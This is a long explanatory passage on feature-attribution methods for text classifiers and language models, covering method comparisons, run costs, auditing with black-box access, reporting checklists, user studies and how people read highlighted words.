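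The dataset can matter as much as the model. Explanations of GPT-2 had a win rate of 52.4% on sentiment texts written in German and 34.1% on English film-review sentences machine-translated into German. A single dataset per language therefore can't show that a method works better in one language than another.

Mersha and colleagues (2025) compared LIME, SHAP, Integrated Gradients, layer-wise relevance propagation and attention weights on five models, from the 14.5-million-parameter TinyBERT to DeBERTa-xlarge. They ranked LIME first overall. With DeBERTa-xlarge on film reviews, LIME's agreement with human highlights was 0.97, compared with 0.66 for SHAP and 0.37 for Integrated Gradients. Three machine-learning experts marked the highlights in 100 texts per dataset. But with BERT-base on tweets, LIME came third, behind relevance propagation and SHAP.

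None of the study's four measures tests faithfulness by removing words or planting an answer. The study counts a method as consistent if models with similar attention weights get similar explanations, so attention weights score 0.9999 almost by definition. Its robustness measure is the average change in a word's score after a small edit, without rescaling, which favors methods that produce small scores, such as attention weights spread over hundreds of tokens. The study is useful evidence about which explanations resemble human highlights on larger models, but it gives little reason to think that LIME describes those models most accurately.

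### Why the rankings conflict

White-box methods did not consistently outperform black-box ones. Black-box LIME scored within 0.02 of white-box Integrated Gradients on stitched film-review sentences and slightly higher than it on long reviews. With one planted word, LIME equalled the gradient norm on BERT. In the trigger test, four black-box methods, including Kernel SHAP, beat the only white-box method. White-box access made a clear difference with two planted words on BERT, where the gradient norm scored 0.97 and LIME 0.75.

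Settings can matter more than the choice of method. In a test on BERT with two planted words, changing the baseline of Integrated Gradients from the mask token to the padding token lowered its score from 0.58 to 0.30. LIME found a single planted word in 67% of toxic comments when it used 100 altered copies of each comment, and in 98% when it used 1,000. A study that gives one method a good setting and another a bad one ranks the settings rather than the methods, and readers can't tell from a method's name which setting was used.

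Architecture also changes how the methods rank, but the evidence on how is mixed. Bastings and colleagues suggest that gradients are less noisy in BERT because it has residual connections, which carry each layer's input past the layer unchanged. In the 2020 study, however, gradient norms were also the most faithful methods for LSTMs. On sentence pairs, the plain gradient norm scored 38.3 and LIME 51.9, where lower is better. The two studies tested the LSTM differently. The 2020 study masked ordinary words in order of saliency, which doesn't require a method to find both halves of a rule, as the test by Bastings and colleagues does.

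The ranking of methods can reverse from one task to another, even when the type of network stays the same. In the retraining tests by Madsen and colleagues, Integrated Gradients was the worst method for an LSTM on film reviews but among the best on synthetic question-answering tasks.

Longer texts are usually harder to explain. For BERT on long film reviews, the most faithful method in the 2020 study scored 49.05, while randomly assigned scores got 49.26 (lower is better). That difference is negligible, especially since the method's results varied by about 9 points between trained copies of the model. Occlusion scored 69.0, much worse than random. The test set had only 199 reviews, but planted words were also harder to find in long texts.

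*ICE* found the opposite for several models. For the Qwen model, attention's win rate rose from 68.4% on short film-review sentences to 94.9% on long reviews. The difference may come from the measure, because a win rate ignores the size of the margin over random words. The top 20% of a long review is dozens of words, so random selections of that size tend to resemble one another, and a method with a slight but real advantage can beat them almost every time. The 2020 study measured how far performance fell, so a slight advantage would appear as only a small difference in its results.

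## Choosing a method for the access, cost and model at hand

Access and cost rule out many methods before accuracy matters. Nearly every method runs in a few minutes on a small classifier whose weights are available, but a user who pays for each call to a large model may be able to afford only occlusion.

### Counting model runs and their price

The table shows the number of model runs needed for one explanation of a text with 300 one-token words. The prices are based on the rates for Claude Fable 5.2, a large model from Anthropic. *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (Franzen, 2026) lists these as $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens.

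| Method | Forward passes | Backward passes | Input price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient, gradient times input, AttnLRP | 1 | 1 | Not available |
| Integrated Gradients, 100 steps | 100 | 100 | Not available |
| Occlusion of 15 sentences | 16 | 0 | $0.04 |
| Occlusion of 300 words | 301 | 0 | $0.72 |
| SHAP's Partition explainer, default limit | 500 | 0 | $1.20 |
| LIME by default, or Kernel SHAP with as many copies | 5,000 | 0 | $12.00 |

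For LIME, 5,000 calls of 300 tokens each use 1.5 million tokens, which cost $12 at $8 per million. This assumes that LIME replaces each removed word with a mask, so every copy keeps its length. If LIME deletes the words instead, the copies are about half as long on average and cost about $6.

Output can cost more than input. A one-token label adds only $0.20 over 5,000 calls, but if the model writes 200 tokens of reasoning before each label, the output costs $40.

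A long instruction also raises the cost, because every call repeats it. With 2,000 tokens of guidelines and examples, 5,000 calls send 10 million extra tokens, which cost $80 at the full rate. Providers charge less for the opening of a prompt if they have already processed and stored it. Anthropic charges $0.20 per million such tokens with Fable 5.2, so the repeated instruction would cost about $2, plus a small charge for storing it. The instruction has to come before the text, because the discount applies only to an identical opening.

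Explanations are rarely urgent, so they suit batch processing, which Microsoft's *Azure OpenAI Service pricing overview* lists at half price for results within 24 hours. The choice of model affects the cost even more. CostBench's *OpenAI API Usage Pricing* lists OpenAI's small gpt-6-luna at $0.10 per million input tokens, which cuts the $12 to 15 cents. Using the small model helps only if it is the classifier being explained or imitates that classifier well enough.

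Testing a method takes a few hundred explanations. For 300 texts, LIME costs $3,600 at the Fable rate and occlusion costs $216. It makes sense to start with the cheaper method and pay for more calls only if its results fail the tests or don't answer the question.

### A bag-of-words support vector machine

A linear support vector machine (SVM) that uses a bag of words ignores word order and learns one weight per word. Its score for a text is

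score = Σ *w*ᵢ*x*ᵢ + *b*

where *w*ᵢ is the weight of word *i*, *x*ᵢ is its count in the text and *b* is a constant. A positive score gives one label and a negative score the other. Each word's contribution is exactly *w*ᵢ*x*ᵢ, so there is nothing to estimate.

Suppose a complaint detector gives "refund" a weight of 1.2 and "thanks" a weight of −0.8, with *b* = −0.5. A message with "refund" twice and "thanks" once scores 2.4 − 0.8 − 0.5 = 1.1, and the label is "complaint". Deleting both occurrences of "refund" lowers the score by 2.4. Occlusion, gradient times input and Shapley values with an empty baseline all attribute 2.4 to "refund" and −0.8 to "thanks". LIME's values would differ only because of sampling error and the bias from its ridge penalty.

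An outsider can recover these contributions without seeing the weights. Software often converts an SVM's score into a probability with a logistic curve, which makes the log-odds a linear function of the score. Measuring occlusion in log-odds then gives every contribution multiplied by the same constant, using *n* + 1 calls to the model.

There are two exceptions. An SVM with a curved boundary has no single weight per word, so the user needs black-box methods, which take little compute on such a small model. A model that counts only single words can't treat "not bad" as a phrase. If the developer added two-word features, "not bad" has its own contribution, and the explanation should list it as a phrase rather than divide it between the words.

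Exact arithmetic doesn't guarantee an understandable explanation. *When Benchmarks Lie* (2026) uses the same formula for a linear detector of malicious prompts, but its inputs are internal features of a Llama language model instead of words. One feature had a value of 0.64 and a weight of 3.88, so it added about 2.5 to the score. The feature's name, "Ignore safety", is an interpretation that needs separate evidence.

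### A fine-tuned BERT classifier with open weights

A user who runs a BERT-type classifier on their own computer has full access to the model, and each run takes little compute. Islam and Surdeanu (2026), in *A Lightweight Explainable Guardrail for Prompt Safety*, measured 8.28 milliseconds per input on an H100 graphics processor for a model of this kind with 86 million parameters. At that speed, occluding 300 words one at a time takes 2.5 seconds and LIME takes 41 seconds. Processing many altered copies of the text at once shortens both times.

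A reasonable first step is the L2 norm of the gradient, which did well at finding planted words in BERT and takes one backward pass. The norm has no sign, so occlusion should follow to show which label each important word supports. If the scores have to add up to the prediction, the user can run Integrated Gradients with a mask baseline and check the total. LIME and SHAP are also practical here, but they rely on heavily shortened texts, so they make more sense as a check on the other methods than as a starting point.

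BERT accepts at most 512 tokens, and software usually cuts off the rest of a longer document without a warning. Deleting a word near the beginning then moves a cut-off word inside the limit, so the change in output reflects both the deleted word and the added one. Replacing the word with a mask token avoids this because it keeps the length constant. Words beyond the limit have no effect on the label, but the explanation should mark them as cut off instead of giving them a score of zero.

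A service that must explain thousands of texts a day may want something faster than LIME. In *PLEX*, Rahulamathavan, Farooq and De Silva (2025) trained a small network to predict LIME or SHAP scores from BERT's vectors. After training on about 400 explained sentences per class, it could score new sentences without altered copies of them. Its scores agreed with LIME and SHAP in about 92% of cases, and it cut computation by four orders of magnitude.

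PLEX learns to reproduce LIME's mistakes as well as its successes, so agreement with LIME does not show that PLEX's explanations are faithful to the classifier. PLEX also needs the classifier's internal vectors, and anyone who has those can usually compute a gradient, which requires no training set. PLEX is worth using mainly for an organisation that has already tested LIME or SHAP on its classifier and wants the same kind of score for many texts.

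### A prompt-safety classifier explained with SHAP

Islam and Surdeanu mainly study guardrails, small classifiers that label a user's prompt "safe" or "unsafe" before a language model answers it. Reviewers may need to know why a guardrail blocked a prompt. Islam and Surdeanu compare two ways to explain this. One applies SHAP or LIME to an ordinary classifier, and the other trains a classifier, called LEG, to mark the unsafe words itself.

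The ordinary classifiers were versions of DeBERTa, a relative of BERT, trained on one of three sets of prompts. Islam and Surdeanu explained them as follows:

1. SHAP masked groups of tokens and scored each token by its effect on the probability of "unsafe".
2. The scores of tokens belonging to the same word were added together.
3. Words above a threshold counted as "unsafe". The threshold was the one that gave the best match with reference labels on a separate set of prompts.
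4. LIME went through the same conversion, with 1,500 copies per prompt and at most 25 words per explanation.

Another model, GPT-4o-mini, produced the reference labels. It answered two leading questions about each prompt: why it was safe, and why it was unsafe. If both answers agreed with the prompt's true label, the words that appeared in both became the reference. The table gives F1 scores for the larger models, tested on the same kind of prompts they were trained on. F1 combines the share of marked words that are in the reference with the share of reference words that are marked, and a perfect score is 100.

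| Source of word labels | AEGIS2.0 | WildGuardMix | ToxicChat |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 31.74 | 33.40 | 17.69 |
| SHAP | 45.94 | 39.88 | 21.47 |
| Separate word classifier | 69.53 | 70.36 | 45.49 |
| LEG | 79.60 | 75.83 | 65.99 |

In Islam and Surdeanu's tests, SHAP and LIME matched GPT-4o-mini's choice of words less well than LEG and the word classifier did. This is a narrower finding than the paper's conclusion that post-hoc methods are less effective. LEG and the word classifier had been trained on GPT-4o-mini's labels, whereas SHAP and LIME used those labels only to set a threshold. Agreement with GPT-4o-mini, like agreement with human highlights, also measures plausibility rather than faithfulness. The labels themselves are an imperfect reference, since a human expert who marked 50 prompts from each set agreed with GPT-4o-mini only moderately (Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance,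 was between 0.44 and 0.55).

The study tests LEG's faithfulness by masking the words it marks. On AEGIS2.0, masking the top three words lowered the larger LEG model's F1 for detecting unsafe prompts from 87.75 to 37.8. Without the same test on words picked by SHAP, by LIME and at random, this drop doesn't show that LEG's explanations are more faithful than SHAP's or LIME's.

The stronger argument for LEG is speed. The larger version labels a prompt and marks its words in 14.57 milliseconds. Running a classifier of that speed on LIME's 1,500 copies one after another would take about 22 seconds, too long for a check that has to finish before a chatbot replies. A guardrail could use built-in word labels for every prompt and leave SHAP or occlusion for disputed cases, where a reviewer has time and wants to know what the classifier relied on.

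### Memory limits with large open models

When a large language model classifies text, the label is the next token it generates. If the weights are open, the user can explain the logit for "positive" minus the logit for "negative" at that position. Every gradient method is available in principle, but memory is usually the obstacle.

At two bytes per parameter, a model with 8 billion parameters takes 16 gigabytes of memory and one with 70 billion takes 140. A forward pass can discard each layer's results once the next layer has used them, but a backward pass needs them, so the software has to keep them. Attention weights are the worst case because their number grows with the square of the text's length. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model has 32 layers with 32 sets of attention weights each. At two bytes each, these weights take about 0.2 gigabytes for 300 tokens and 205 gigabytes for 10,000.

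Some attention software saves memory by recalculating the attention weights during the backward pass instead of storing them. Checkpointing does the same for whole layers, but adds roughly one extra forward pass. Switching off the parameter gradients also helps, because an explanation doesn't need them and they would take another 16 gigabytes in the 8-billion-parameter model.

Integrated Gradients can run its steps one at a time, so it needs little more memory than a single gradient but takes a hundred times as long. Occlusion needs no backward pass, so it may be the only practical choice if a model barely fits on the available hardware or runs on a server that offers only forward passes, even when the weights are open.

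Methods that use second derivatives can need much more memory. Pramanik, Bastian and colleagues (2026) argue in *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)* that these methods help with saturation. The full table of second derivatives has an entry for every pair of numbers in the embeddings. For 300 tokens with 4,096 numbers each, that is 1.5 trillion entries, or about 3 terabytes. HETA avoids building the table by estimating each token's part of it from random samples.

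### A large language model behind a paid interface

A prompted classifier typically consists of an instruction, the text and a limit on the length of the answer. For example, one of the detectors in *When Benchmarks Lie* is a Llama model instructed to answer "SAFE" or "UNSAFE" in at most ten tokens. If the interface to such a model returns probabilities, occlusion works as it does for any other classifier. The probability of a label is then the sum of the probabilities of its variants, such as "Safe" and "SAFE", which are different tokens.

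Many interfaces return only text, without probabilities. If the model samples its words according to their probabilities, the user can estimate a label's probability by asking the same question many times and counting the labels. Telling a probability of 0.80 from one of 0.70 takes about 150 repeats of each version of the text. A 300-word text has 301 versions, the original and one for each word, so the user needs 45,150 calls. These cost $108 at the Fable rate, compared with $0.72 if the interface showed the probability. Even then, about 14 of 300 irrelevant words would appear to matter by chance. Testing 15 sentences instead of 300 words lowers the cost to under $6 and leaves fewer chances for error.

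If the model always picks the most probable word, repeating the question adds no information, and only changes of label are visible. In "not bad film", deleting "not" or "bad" changes the label and deleting "film" doesn't, so the scores are 1, 1 and 0. These scores are correct, but they don't distinguish a probability of 0.10 from one of 0.40.

Even with random sampling turned off, a hosted model can give different answers to the same prompt, for instance because the provider processes it alongside other people's requests. The user should first run the unchanged text about 20 times. If the label changes in 3 of the 20 runs, a single label change after deleting a word is weak evidence that the word mattered. Some altered texts will produce a refusal or a request for more information instead of a label. The user should decide beforehand how to count these answers, since counting them as "negative"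 would make the deleted words look like evidence for "positive".

**The instruction as part of the input.** The model receives the instruction and the text as one prompt. A method that deletes words from the whole prompt may remove "not" from "do not label questions as complaints" and so change the task. The instruction should stay intact when the question is about the text, but when the question is about the prompt's design, the whole instruction or each of its sentences can be treated as a unit. Sarpong and Commey list the choice of unit among the open problems of attribution for language models, with candidates ranging from parts of words to whole retrieved documents.

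The user could also ask the model why it chose the label, which takes one call. However, Rezaee, Safaei and colleagues (2026) object in *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* that this relies on the process being examined and often produces a plausible explanation rather than a faithful one.

### Methods made for text-only answers

*TokenSHAP* (Horovicz and Goldshmidt, 2024) needs no probabilities from the model because it compares the text of the answers. It runs the model on the full prompt, on every version with one token missing, and on a random sample of versions with more tokens missing. It then measures how similar each answer is to the original one, based on the words they share. A token's score is the average similarity when the token is present minus the average when it is absent.

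For one-word labels, the similarity is 1 if the label stays the same and 0 if it changes. If we label probabilities above 0.5 "positive" and use all eight versions of "not bad film", the scores are 0.5 for "not", 0.5 for "bad" and 0 for "film".

Horovicz and Goldshmidt found that including a small share of the random versions could add noise without making the estimates much more accurate. The estimates improved only when the sample reached about 40% of all possible versions, or about 419,000 calls for a 20-token text. Without the random versions, the formula ranks tokens exactly as occlusion does, so plain occlusion with a count of label changes is simpler for classification. TokenSHAP makes more sense for longer answers, which can change by degrees.

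Rezaee and colleagues train a surrogate on the target model's past prompts and answers. The surrogate learns which sentences of a prompt go with which sentences of an answer, and they then train a second network to pick out the influential prompt sentences. After training, an explanation needs no calls to the target model. But the method is observational, so it finds prompt sentences that fit the answer without establishing that removing them would change it. A one-word label also gives the surrogate very little to match, so the method looks better suited to explaining written answers than to classification.

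### Explaining a cheaper model instead

Large language models often behave alike, so an explanation of a small one may also fit a large one. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Revitalizing Black-Box Interpretability*, developed this idea because 50 LIME explanations of GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, took 50,000 calls and cost over $100 even with only 1,000 copies each. Their procedure checks the small model before relying on it:

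1. Explain up to 50 texts with both models, using only texts that both give the same label.
2. Measure how often each explanation's surrogate predicts the large model's label on altered copies.
3. Accept the small model if a statistical test shows that its explanations do at least 90% as well as the large model's own.
4. For each new text, run both models once. If the labels agree, explain the small model. If they differ, pay for an explanation of the large one.

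For GPT-4o, the best small models cut the cost of explaining sentiment labels by a factor of 10 through paid interfaces and 14 on the user's own computer. For multiple-choice questions, the factors were about 5 and 6. The check rarely accepted an unsuitable model (average precision was 98.9%), but with LIME it also rejected about a fifth of the suitable ones.

Predicting labels on altered copies is a fairly easy test, because if most copies keep their label, a surrogate can score well even when it ranks the wrong words highest. Liu and colleagues have better evidence from a practical task, removing harmful examples from GPT-4o's prompts. GPT-4o's accuracy on film-review sentences recovered to 94.0% when they used the small model's explanations to choose what to remove, to 94.2% when they used GPT-4o's own, and to 87.1% with random deletion.

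A small model is therefore useful for suggesting candidates, such as the five words most likely to matter, which the user can check by deleting each one and calling the large model. It is a poor substitute for the large model when the user is looking for faults, because explaining it will not reveal a peculiarity that only the large model has, such as a large change in its prediction when one surname appears.

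### Auditors with black-box access

An outside auditor often has the same access as a paying customer. With that access, the auditor can use black-box methods, deletion tests and comparisons with random words, but not white-box methods or removal rules that work inside the model, such as zero vectors and blocked attention.

The greater loss is in checking the explanations. Sarpong and Commey treat the randomization tests as necessary before an attribution can be called an explanation, but an outsider can't run those tests or ROAR. That leaves mainly deletion tests, which give the model odd inputs. The auditor also can't easily confirm that the model behind the interface is the one that decides real cases, or that it stayed the same throughout the audit.

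A model's owner can also make its explanations misleading, so an auditor should never treat a reassuring attribution as sufficient evidence.

The model's owner could help a great deal in three ways without revealing the weights. Returning probabilities would help most, since one call would then replace about 150 in the example above. Keeping the model version fixed during the audit would make the results repeatable. Providing an interface that returns gradients, of the kind Casper and colleagues describe, would make most of the missing methods available.

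Without any of these, direct tests on realistic texts are usually better evidence than word scores. If changing only the surname reverses the decision in 40 of 500 applications, that finding doesn't depend on a baseline, a kernel or a rule for sharing credit. Attributions are still useful for deciding which words to change.

### What to report

A method's name leaves many choices unspecified, so Sarpong and Commey propose a ten-item checklist for recording them. They note that it is not an agreed standard. The table applies the checklist to an invented case, a film-review classifier explained with Integrated Gradients.

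| Item | Example entry |
|---|---|
| 1. Model and output | BERT-base trained on film reviews, version 2; log-odds of "positive" |
| 2. Units and display | Words, as sums of token scores; signs kept; colours scaled to the largest score in each text |
| 3. Baseline | Mask tokens throughout, with log-odds of 0.10 |
| 4. Meaning of "absent" | The mask token's embedding replaces the word's |
| 5. Path or sampling | Straight line, 100 steps |
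| 6. Mathematical properties | Has completeness; lacks consistency |
| 7. Approximation and randomness | Scores add up to 3.25 instead of 3.30; no random steps |
| 8. Sanity check | Correlation of 0.05 with explanations after randomizing the weights |
| 9. Faithfulness and stability | Comprehensiveness of 0.41, against 0.12 for random words; same top three words after a small edit in 88% of texts |
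| 10. Known weaknesses | Points on the line match no real words; opposite effects can cancel |

For LIME or SHAP, the seventh item should include the number of copies, the random seeds and the variation between runs. *Context-Adaptive Inference* (2026) has a shorter checklist that also includes the running time, the hardware and any computing limits that affected the result. These details help a reader judge whether 500 copies were chosen deliberately or were the most the computing budget allowed. An auditor without access to the weights should write "not possible" under the eighth item, because a blank could look like an oversight.

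The record for a prompted language model also needs the complete prompt, the exact model version, the dates of the calls, the sampling settings, the number of repeats, and the rule for handling answers that weren't labels. Providers withdraw old models, so the calls may be impossible to repeat a year later, even with a perfect record. Saving every altered text with the model's raw answer partly solves this, because another researcher can then refit the surrogate, try a different kernel width or recount the label changes without the original model.

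## Putting explanations in front of people

A ten-item record is useful to researchers and auditors. Most other readers see only some coloured words or a short bar chart, which they need for practical tasks such as choosing between two classifiers, predicting what one will do, or overruling it when it is wrong. LIME's inventors reported good results in tests with people in 2016, but later experiments found much less benefit.

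### Choosing and repairing a classifier with LIME

Ribeiro and colleagues returned to the newsgroup classifier that relied on words such as "Posting". It correctly labelled 94.0% of held-out posts but only 57.3% of web pages about the same two subjects (819 pages for each), not far above guessing. A second classifier, trained after the researchers had removed many of the misleading words by hand, scored 88.6% on the posts and 69.0% on the web pages. Anyone choosing by accuracy on the posts would therefore have picked the classifier that did worse on the web pages.

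The researchers then asked workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, which classifier would do better in the real world. The workers knew the basics of religion but were not experts in machine learning. They saw six posts with explanations from both classifiers side by side, of at most six words each. The test had four versions, with 100 workers each, which combined two ways of explaining with two ways of choosing posts. The explanations came either from LIME or from a simpler method that keeps removing the most influential word, and the posts were either random or chosen for coverage, as in SP-LIME. Workers mostly picked the better classifier in all four versions, and did best with LIME and the posts chosen for coverage.

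In a second experiment, workers tried to repair the worse classifier. Ten people each looked at ten explained posts and marked words the classifier should not use, and the researchers retrained it separately for each person without the words they had marked. Five new people then repeated this for each of the ten resulting classifiers, and a third round produced 250 classifiers. Accuracy on the web pages improved, although the workers didn't know those pages existed. The three rounds took just under 11 minutes of work per finished classifier.

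In a third experiment, the researchers deliberately trained a classifier to tell wolves from huskies in photographs by the snow in the background. They showed its predictions to 27 graduate students who had studied machine learning. Before seeing explanations, 10 of them trusted the classifier and 12 mentioned snow as a possible clue. Afterwards, 3 trusted it and 25 mentioned snow.

All three experiments involved a fault that people can recognise at a glance, since an email header has nothing to do with religion and snow is not part of a wolf. None had a control group that saw the same material without explanations, so they don't show how much the explanations added. The simpler method also worked in the first experiment, which suggests that almost any reasonable list of influential words would expose a fault this obvious.

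### Less obvious faults

Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni (2019), in *Human-grounded Evaluations of Explanation Methods for Text Classification*, also asked people to choose between two classifiers, but the worse one had no such giveaway. It had too little training when the texts were product reviews, and had learned from only a few narrow topics when they were abstracts of scientific papers. The researchers scored each answer from −1 (confident and wrong) to 1 (confident and right).

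They set two more tasks. In one, people saw only the three words or phrases that most supported a confident prediction, and guessed the label. In the other, they saw evidence for and against an uncertain prediction, along with the predicted label and its probability, and tried to work out the true label without reading the text. In total, 367 people worked on the reviews and 121 on the abstracts. The table gives average scores for four of the nine methods, with reviews first and abstracts second.

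| Explanation | Choose the better classifier | Guess the predicted label | Find the true label |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | −0.02, 0.03 | 0.69, 0.70 | 0.02, −0.02 |
| Relevance propagation, words | 0.00, −0.03 | 0.13, 0.26 | −0.02, −0.06 |
| Relevance propagation, phrases | −0.07, 0.12 | 0.26, 0.44 | 0.08, 0.17 |
| Random words | 0.02, −0.11 | 0.06, 0.07 | 0.05, 0.01 |

For reviews, no method helped people choose the better classifier. The highest score, 0.07, was not significantly different from the score for random words. The results probably differ from those of LIME's first experiment because the classifiers had different faults. An undertrained classifier still relies on words that sound relevant to a review, so its explanations look normal.

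LIME was by far the best at conveying which label the classifier had chosen, scoring 0.64 even when that label was wrong. This helps a developer looking for the cause of a mistake, but it also means that LIME can make a wrong prediction look well supported to someone deciding whether to accept it. In the third task, people often agreed with the classifier when it was wrong. Their average score on misclassified reviews was −0.45 with LIME and −0.43 with random words, so the displayed label and probability probably misled them more than the explanation did.

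### Predicting what a classifier will do

Someone who understands a classifier should be able to predict its output, an ability that researchers call simulatability. Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, tested it with 32 students who had taken a course in computer science or statistics. They collected 2,166 answers in two kinds of test:

- **Forward simulation:** students study 16 texts with the classifier's labels and predict its labels for new texts. They then study the same 16 texts with explanations and predict again.
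- **Counterfactual simulation:** students see a text and its label and predict the label of an edited version. They then do the same with an explanation of the original text.

The classifier was wrong on half of the texts, so students could not succeed at guessing its predictions by working out the correct labels. Many earlier tests lacked this safeguard, and some explained the same predictions that people were supposed to guess.

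Without explanations, students correctly predicted about 63% of the labels for sentences from film reviews. LIME raised this by 0.99 percentage points and Anchors by 1.71, but neither change was statistically significant. The 95% interval for LIME runs from roughly −9 to +11 points, so a moderate benefit is still possible. On a table of personal data used to predict income, LIME raised accuracy by a statistically significant 11.25 points. LIME probably helped more here because every row of a table has the same columns, so what students learned from one row applied to the next, whereas two reviews may share few important words.

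In one failure, LIME's explanation gave no sign that changing three words would reverse the classifier's label. The classifier labelled "A bittersweet film, simple in form but rich with human events" positive, but labelled it negative when "bittersweet", "rich" and "human" were changed to "teary", "vibrant" and "devoid". LIME's explanation of the original sentence listed all three original words, with weights below 0.04 against a base value of 0.91.

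Students also rated how well each explanation showed the reasons for a prediction. LIME got the highest average rating for text, 4.78 out of 7, but Hase and Bansal found no evidence that students predicted better with explanations they rated highly. A satisfaction survey is therefore a poor substitute for testing what people can do with an explanation.

### Making decisions with a classifier's help

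Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, measured whether explanations improve people's decisions. They recruited 1,626 people for three tasks and kept about 100 for each version of each task. In two tasks, one with beer reviews and one with book reviews, participants labelled 50 reviews as positive or negative with help from a RoBERTa classifier. Some also saw the words that most influenced the classifier, found with LIME and highlighted in the text. The third task used law school admission questions, with written explanations instead of highlighted words.

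The researchers chose reviews on which the classifier was 84% accurate, about as good as people. Many earlier studies had used classifiers that were far more accurate than people. In one study of fake hotel reviews, accuracy was 51.1% for people alone, 87.0% for the classifier alone, and 74.6% for people with the classifier's help. Explanations can look useful in such a study just by persuading people to agree with the classifier, even though the classifier would be more accurate alone.

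On beer reviews, people working alone were right 82% of the time. When they also saw the classifier's label and confidence, they reached 89%, better than either people or the classifier alone. Adding LIME's highlights gave 88%, not a significant difference. Results for book reviews were similar, and replacing LIME's words with phrases chosen by one of the researchers did not help significantly either.

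On beer reviews, the highlights made people more accurate when the classifier was right and less accurate when it was wrong, so the two effects nearly cancelled. On book reviews, however, the highlights raised accuracy by 5% when the classifier was wrong. Bansal and colleagues suggest that the classifier's mistakes on these reviews were easy to spot, so people learned to rely on it less.

It is better to show the classifier's confidence first, but it has to be accurate. RoBERTa's probabilities were poor estimates of how often it was right, so the researchers corrected them using separate data before displaying them.

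### User studies from 2025 and 2026

Recent studies of text explanations mostly measure what people like. Their results broadly match the earlier conclusion that highlighted words are not enough, but they add little evidence about people's decisions.

*Leveraging Mental Models for Human-Centered Explanations* (2026) asked people about explanations of a system that identifies fake reviews. The vast majority judged word highlighting negatively, although a few valued it for quick reading. Participants wanted the highlights combined with reasons, and one asked for a short note beside each highlight explaining its relevance. A word score shows that "amazing" counted towards "fake", but not why. The classifier may treat enthusiasm as suspicious, or it may have learned that fake reviews in its training data happened to use the word.

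The explanation library *EvalxNLP* (Dhaini, Hussain and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model to turn the scores into sentences. The model is instructed to describe the scores and not to explain the prediction itself, which is sensible because any reason it added would be a guess. The 20 people in the accompanying study rated the software's usability above 3 out of 5 on every criterion, but they did so before the language model was added.

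*XAM* (2025) came closer to measuring a useful skill by testing whether people could tell when a model had attributed a text to the wrong author. The results were inconclusive, which is unsurprising with only three participants doing ten tasks each.

Some researchers now use language models instead of people in simulatability tests. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) warns that these models can answer without using the explanation. If a language model can predict the classifier's label from the text alone, its success isn't evidence that the explanation would help a person.

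### How people read coloured words

Even an accurate score can mislead if people misread its colour. Schuff, Jacovi and colleagues (2022), in *Human Interpretation of Saliency-based Explanation Over Text*, showed 50 people 150 short review sentences with words in shades of red. For one word in each sentence, people rated from 1 to 7 how important it had been to the model. The shades were random, so any other pattern in the ratings had to come from the readers or the display. Shade had by far the strongest effect, but several other things also mattered:

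- Ratings rose with word length up to about eight letters, probably because a longer word has a larger coloured area.
- Strongly positive or negative words got higher ratings than neutral words of the same shade. People seem to have mixed in their own view of what should matter in a review.
- A word got a lower rating when other words in its sentence were darker, and ratings were also lower in longer sentences.
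- Ratings rose as people worked through the 150 sentences.

Some people also treated a very light shade as no colour. One participant who saw a red full stop rated it only a 3 because they couldn't see why punctuation would matter. Discounting a highlight this way is a serious problem for debugging, because the most valuable finding may be that the classifier relies on something senseless.

Two further studies, one in German and one with Integrated Gradients scores, confirmed the effect of word length. The second also tried showing each word's score as a small bar instead of a coloured background. Bars of equal width removed the word-length effect but not the influence of the other words' scores. Adjusting the colours to counteract the predicted errors stopped the drift over time but distorted the effect of word length in a new way.

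Neighbouring words also affect how important a word seems. Jacovi, Schuff and colleagues (2023), in *Neighboring Words Affect Human Interpretation of Saliency Explanations*, ran a similar test with 100 people and sentences from Wikipedia. With random scores, a dark "New" could make "York" seem more important, whereas a dark but unrelated neighbour made a word seem less important. SHAP scores also produced neighbour effects, but in a different pattern. For a phrase such as "not bad", it is safer to compute and colour one score for the whole phrase.

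### Choices for the presenter

| Choice | Likely misreading | Safer option |
|---|---|---|
| Colours rescaled for each text | The darkest word mattered a lot, however small its score | One scale for all texts, with raw scores available |
| Unsigned scores | Every dark word supports the label | Two colours, each named after the label it supports |
| Supporting words only | Nothing counts against the label | The strongest opposing words as well |
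| Only the top few words | The rest of the text had no effect | A final entry with the total for all other words, if the scores have completeness |
| A list of words without the text | Each word has its usual meaning | Highlights in the text, or short phrases |
| Scores without the model's confidence | A clear explanation means a reliable prediction | A confidence figure checked against real accuracy |

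A single colour scale can also make low scores hard to see. Jacovi and colleagues divided every SHAP score by 0.405, the largest in their data. On that scale, a score of 0.02 gets 5% of the full colour, which many readers would take for white. But if the top word in a text scores only 0.02, a nearly white explanation is less misleading than a dark red one.

How an explanation displays negative scores can change the apparent ranking of words. In "not bad film", LIME gave "not" +0.37, "bad" +0.07 and "film" −0.14. If absolute values are shown, "film" looks like the second most important word for "positive". *CoAX* (2026), a study of how people read explanations of tabular data, compares signed scores with a version that sets negative scores to zero. That version would hide the score for "film", which is evidence that the surrogate fits badly.

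Showing words that count against the predicted label can also discourage blind agreement. In a pilot study by Bansal and colleagues, people relied less on wrong predictions when they saw highlights for both labels rather than for the predicted label alone, but they also benefited less from correct ones. Highlighting both sides only when the classifier's confidence was below about 89% made people agree less often with uncertain predictions, but did not make their decisions significantly more accurate.

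The number of words in an explanation also affects how convincing it looks. Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni found that when two explanations made about equal sense, people preferred the one with more evidence. Comparisons between classifiers should therefore show the same number of words for each.

A sentence reporting the effect of a tested change avoids most of these problems. For the running example, the sentence could be "Without 'not', the probability of 'positive' falls from 0.80 to 0.10." Readers don't need to interpret a colour, and anyone with access to the classifier can check the claim.

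### The legal right to an explanation in the EU

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions that rely solely on automated processing and significantly affect a person. It also gives the person a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved". In a 2025 case about a credit check by Dun & Bradstreet Austria, the EU's Court of Justice held that giving someone a complex formula does not satisfy this right. The court suggested that it might be enough to tell the person how far different data would have changed the result.

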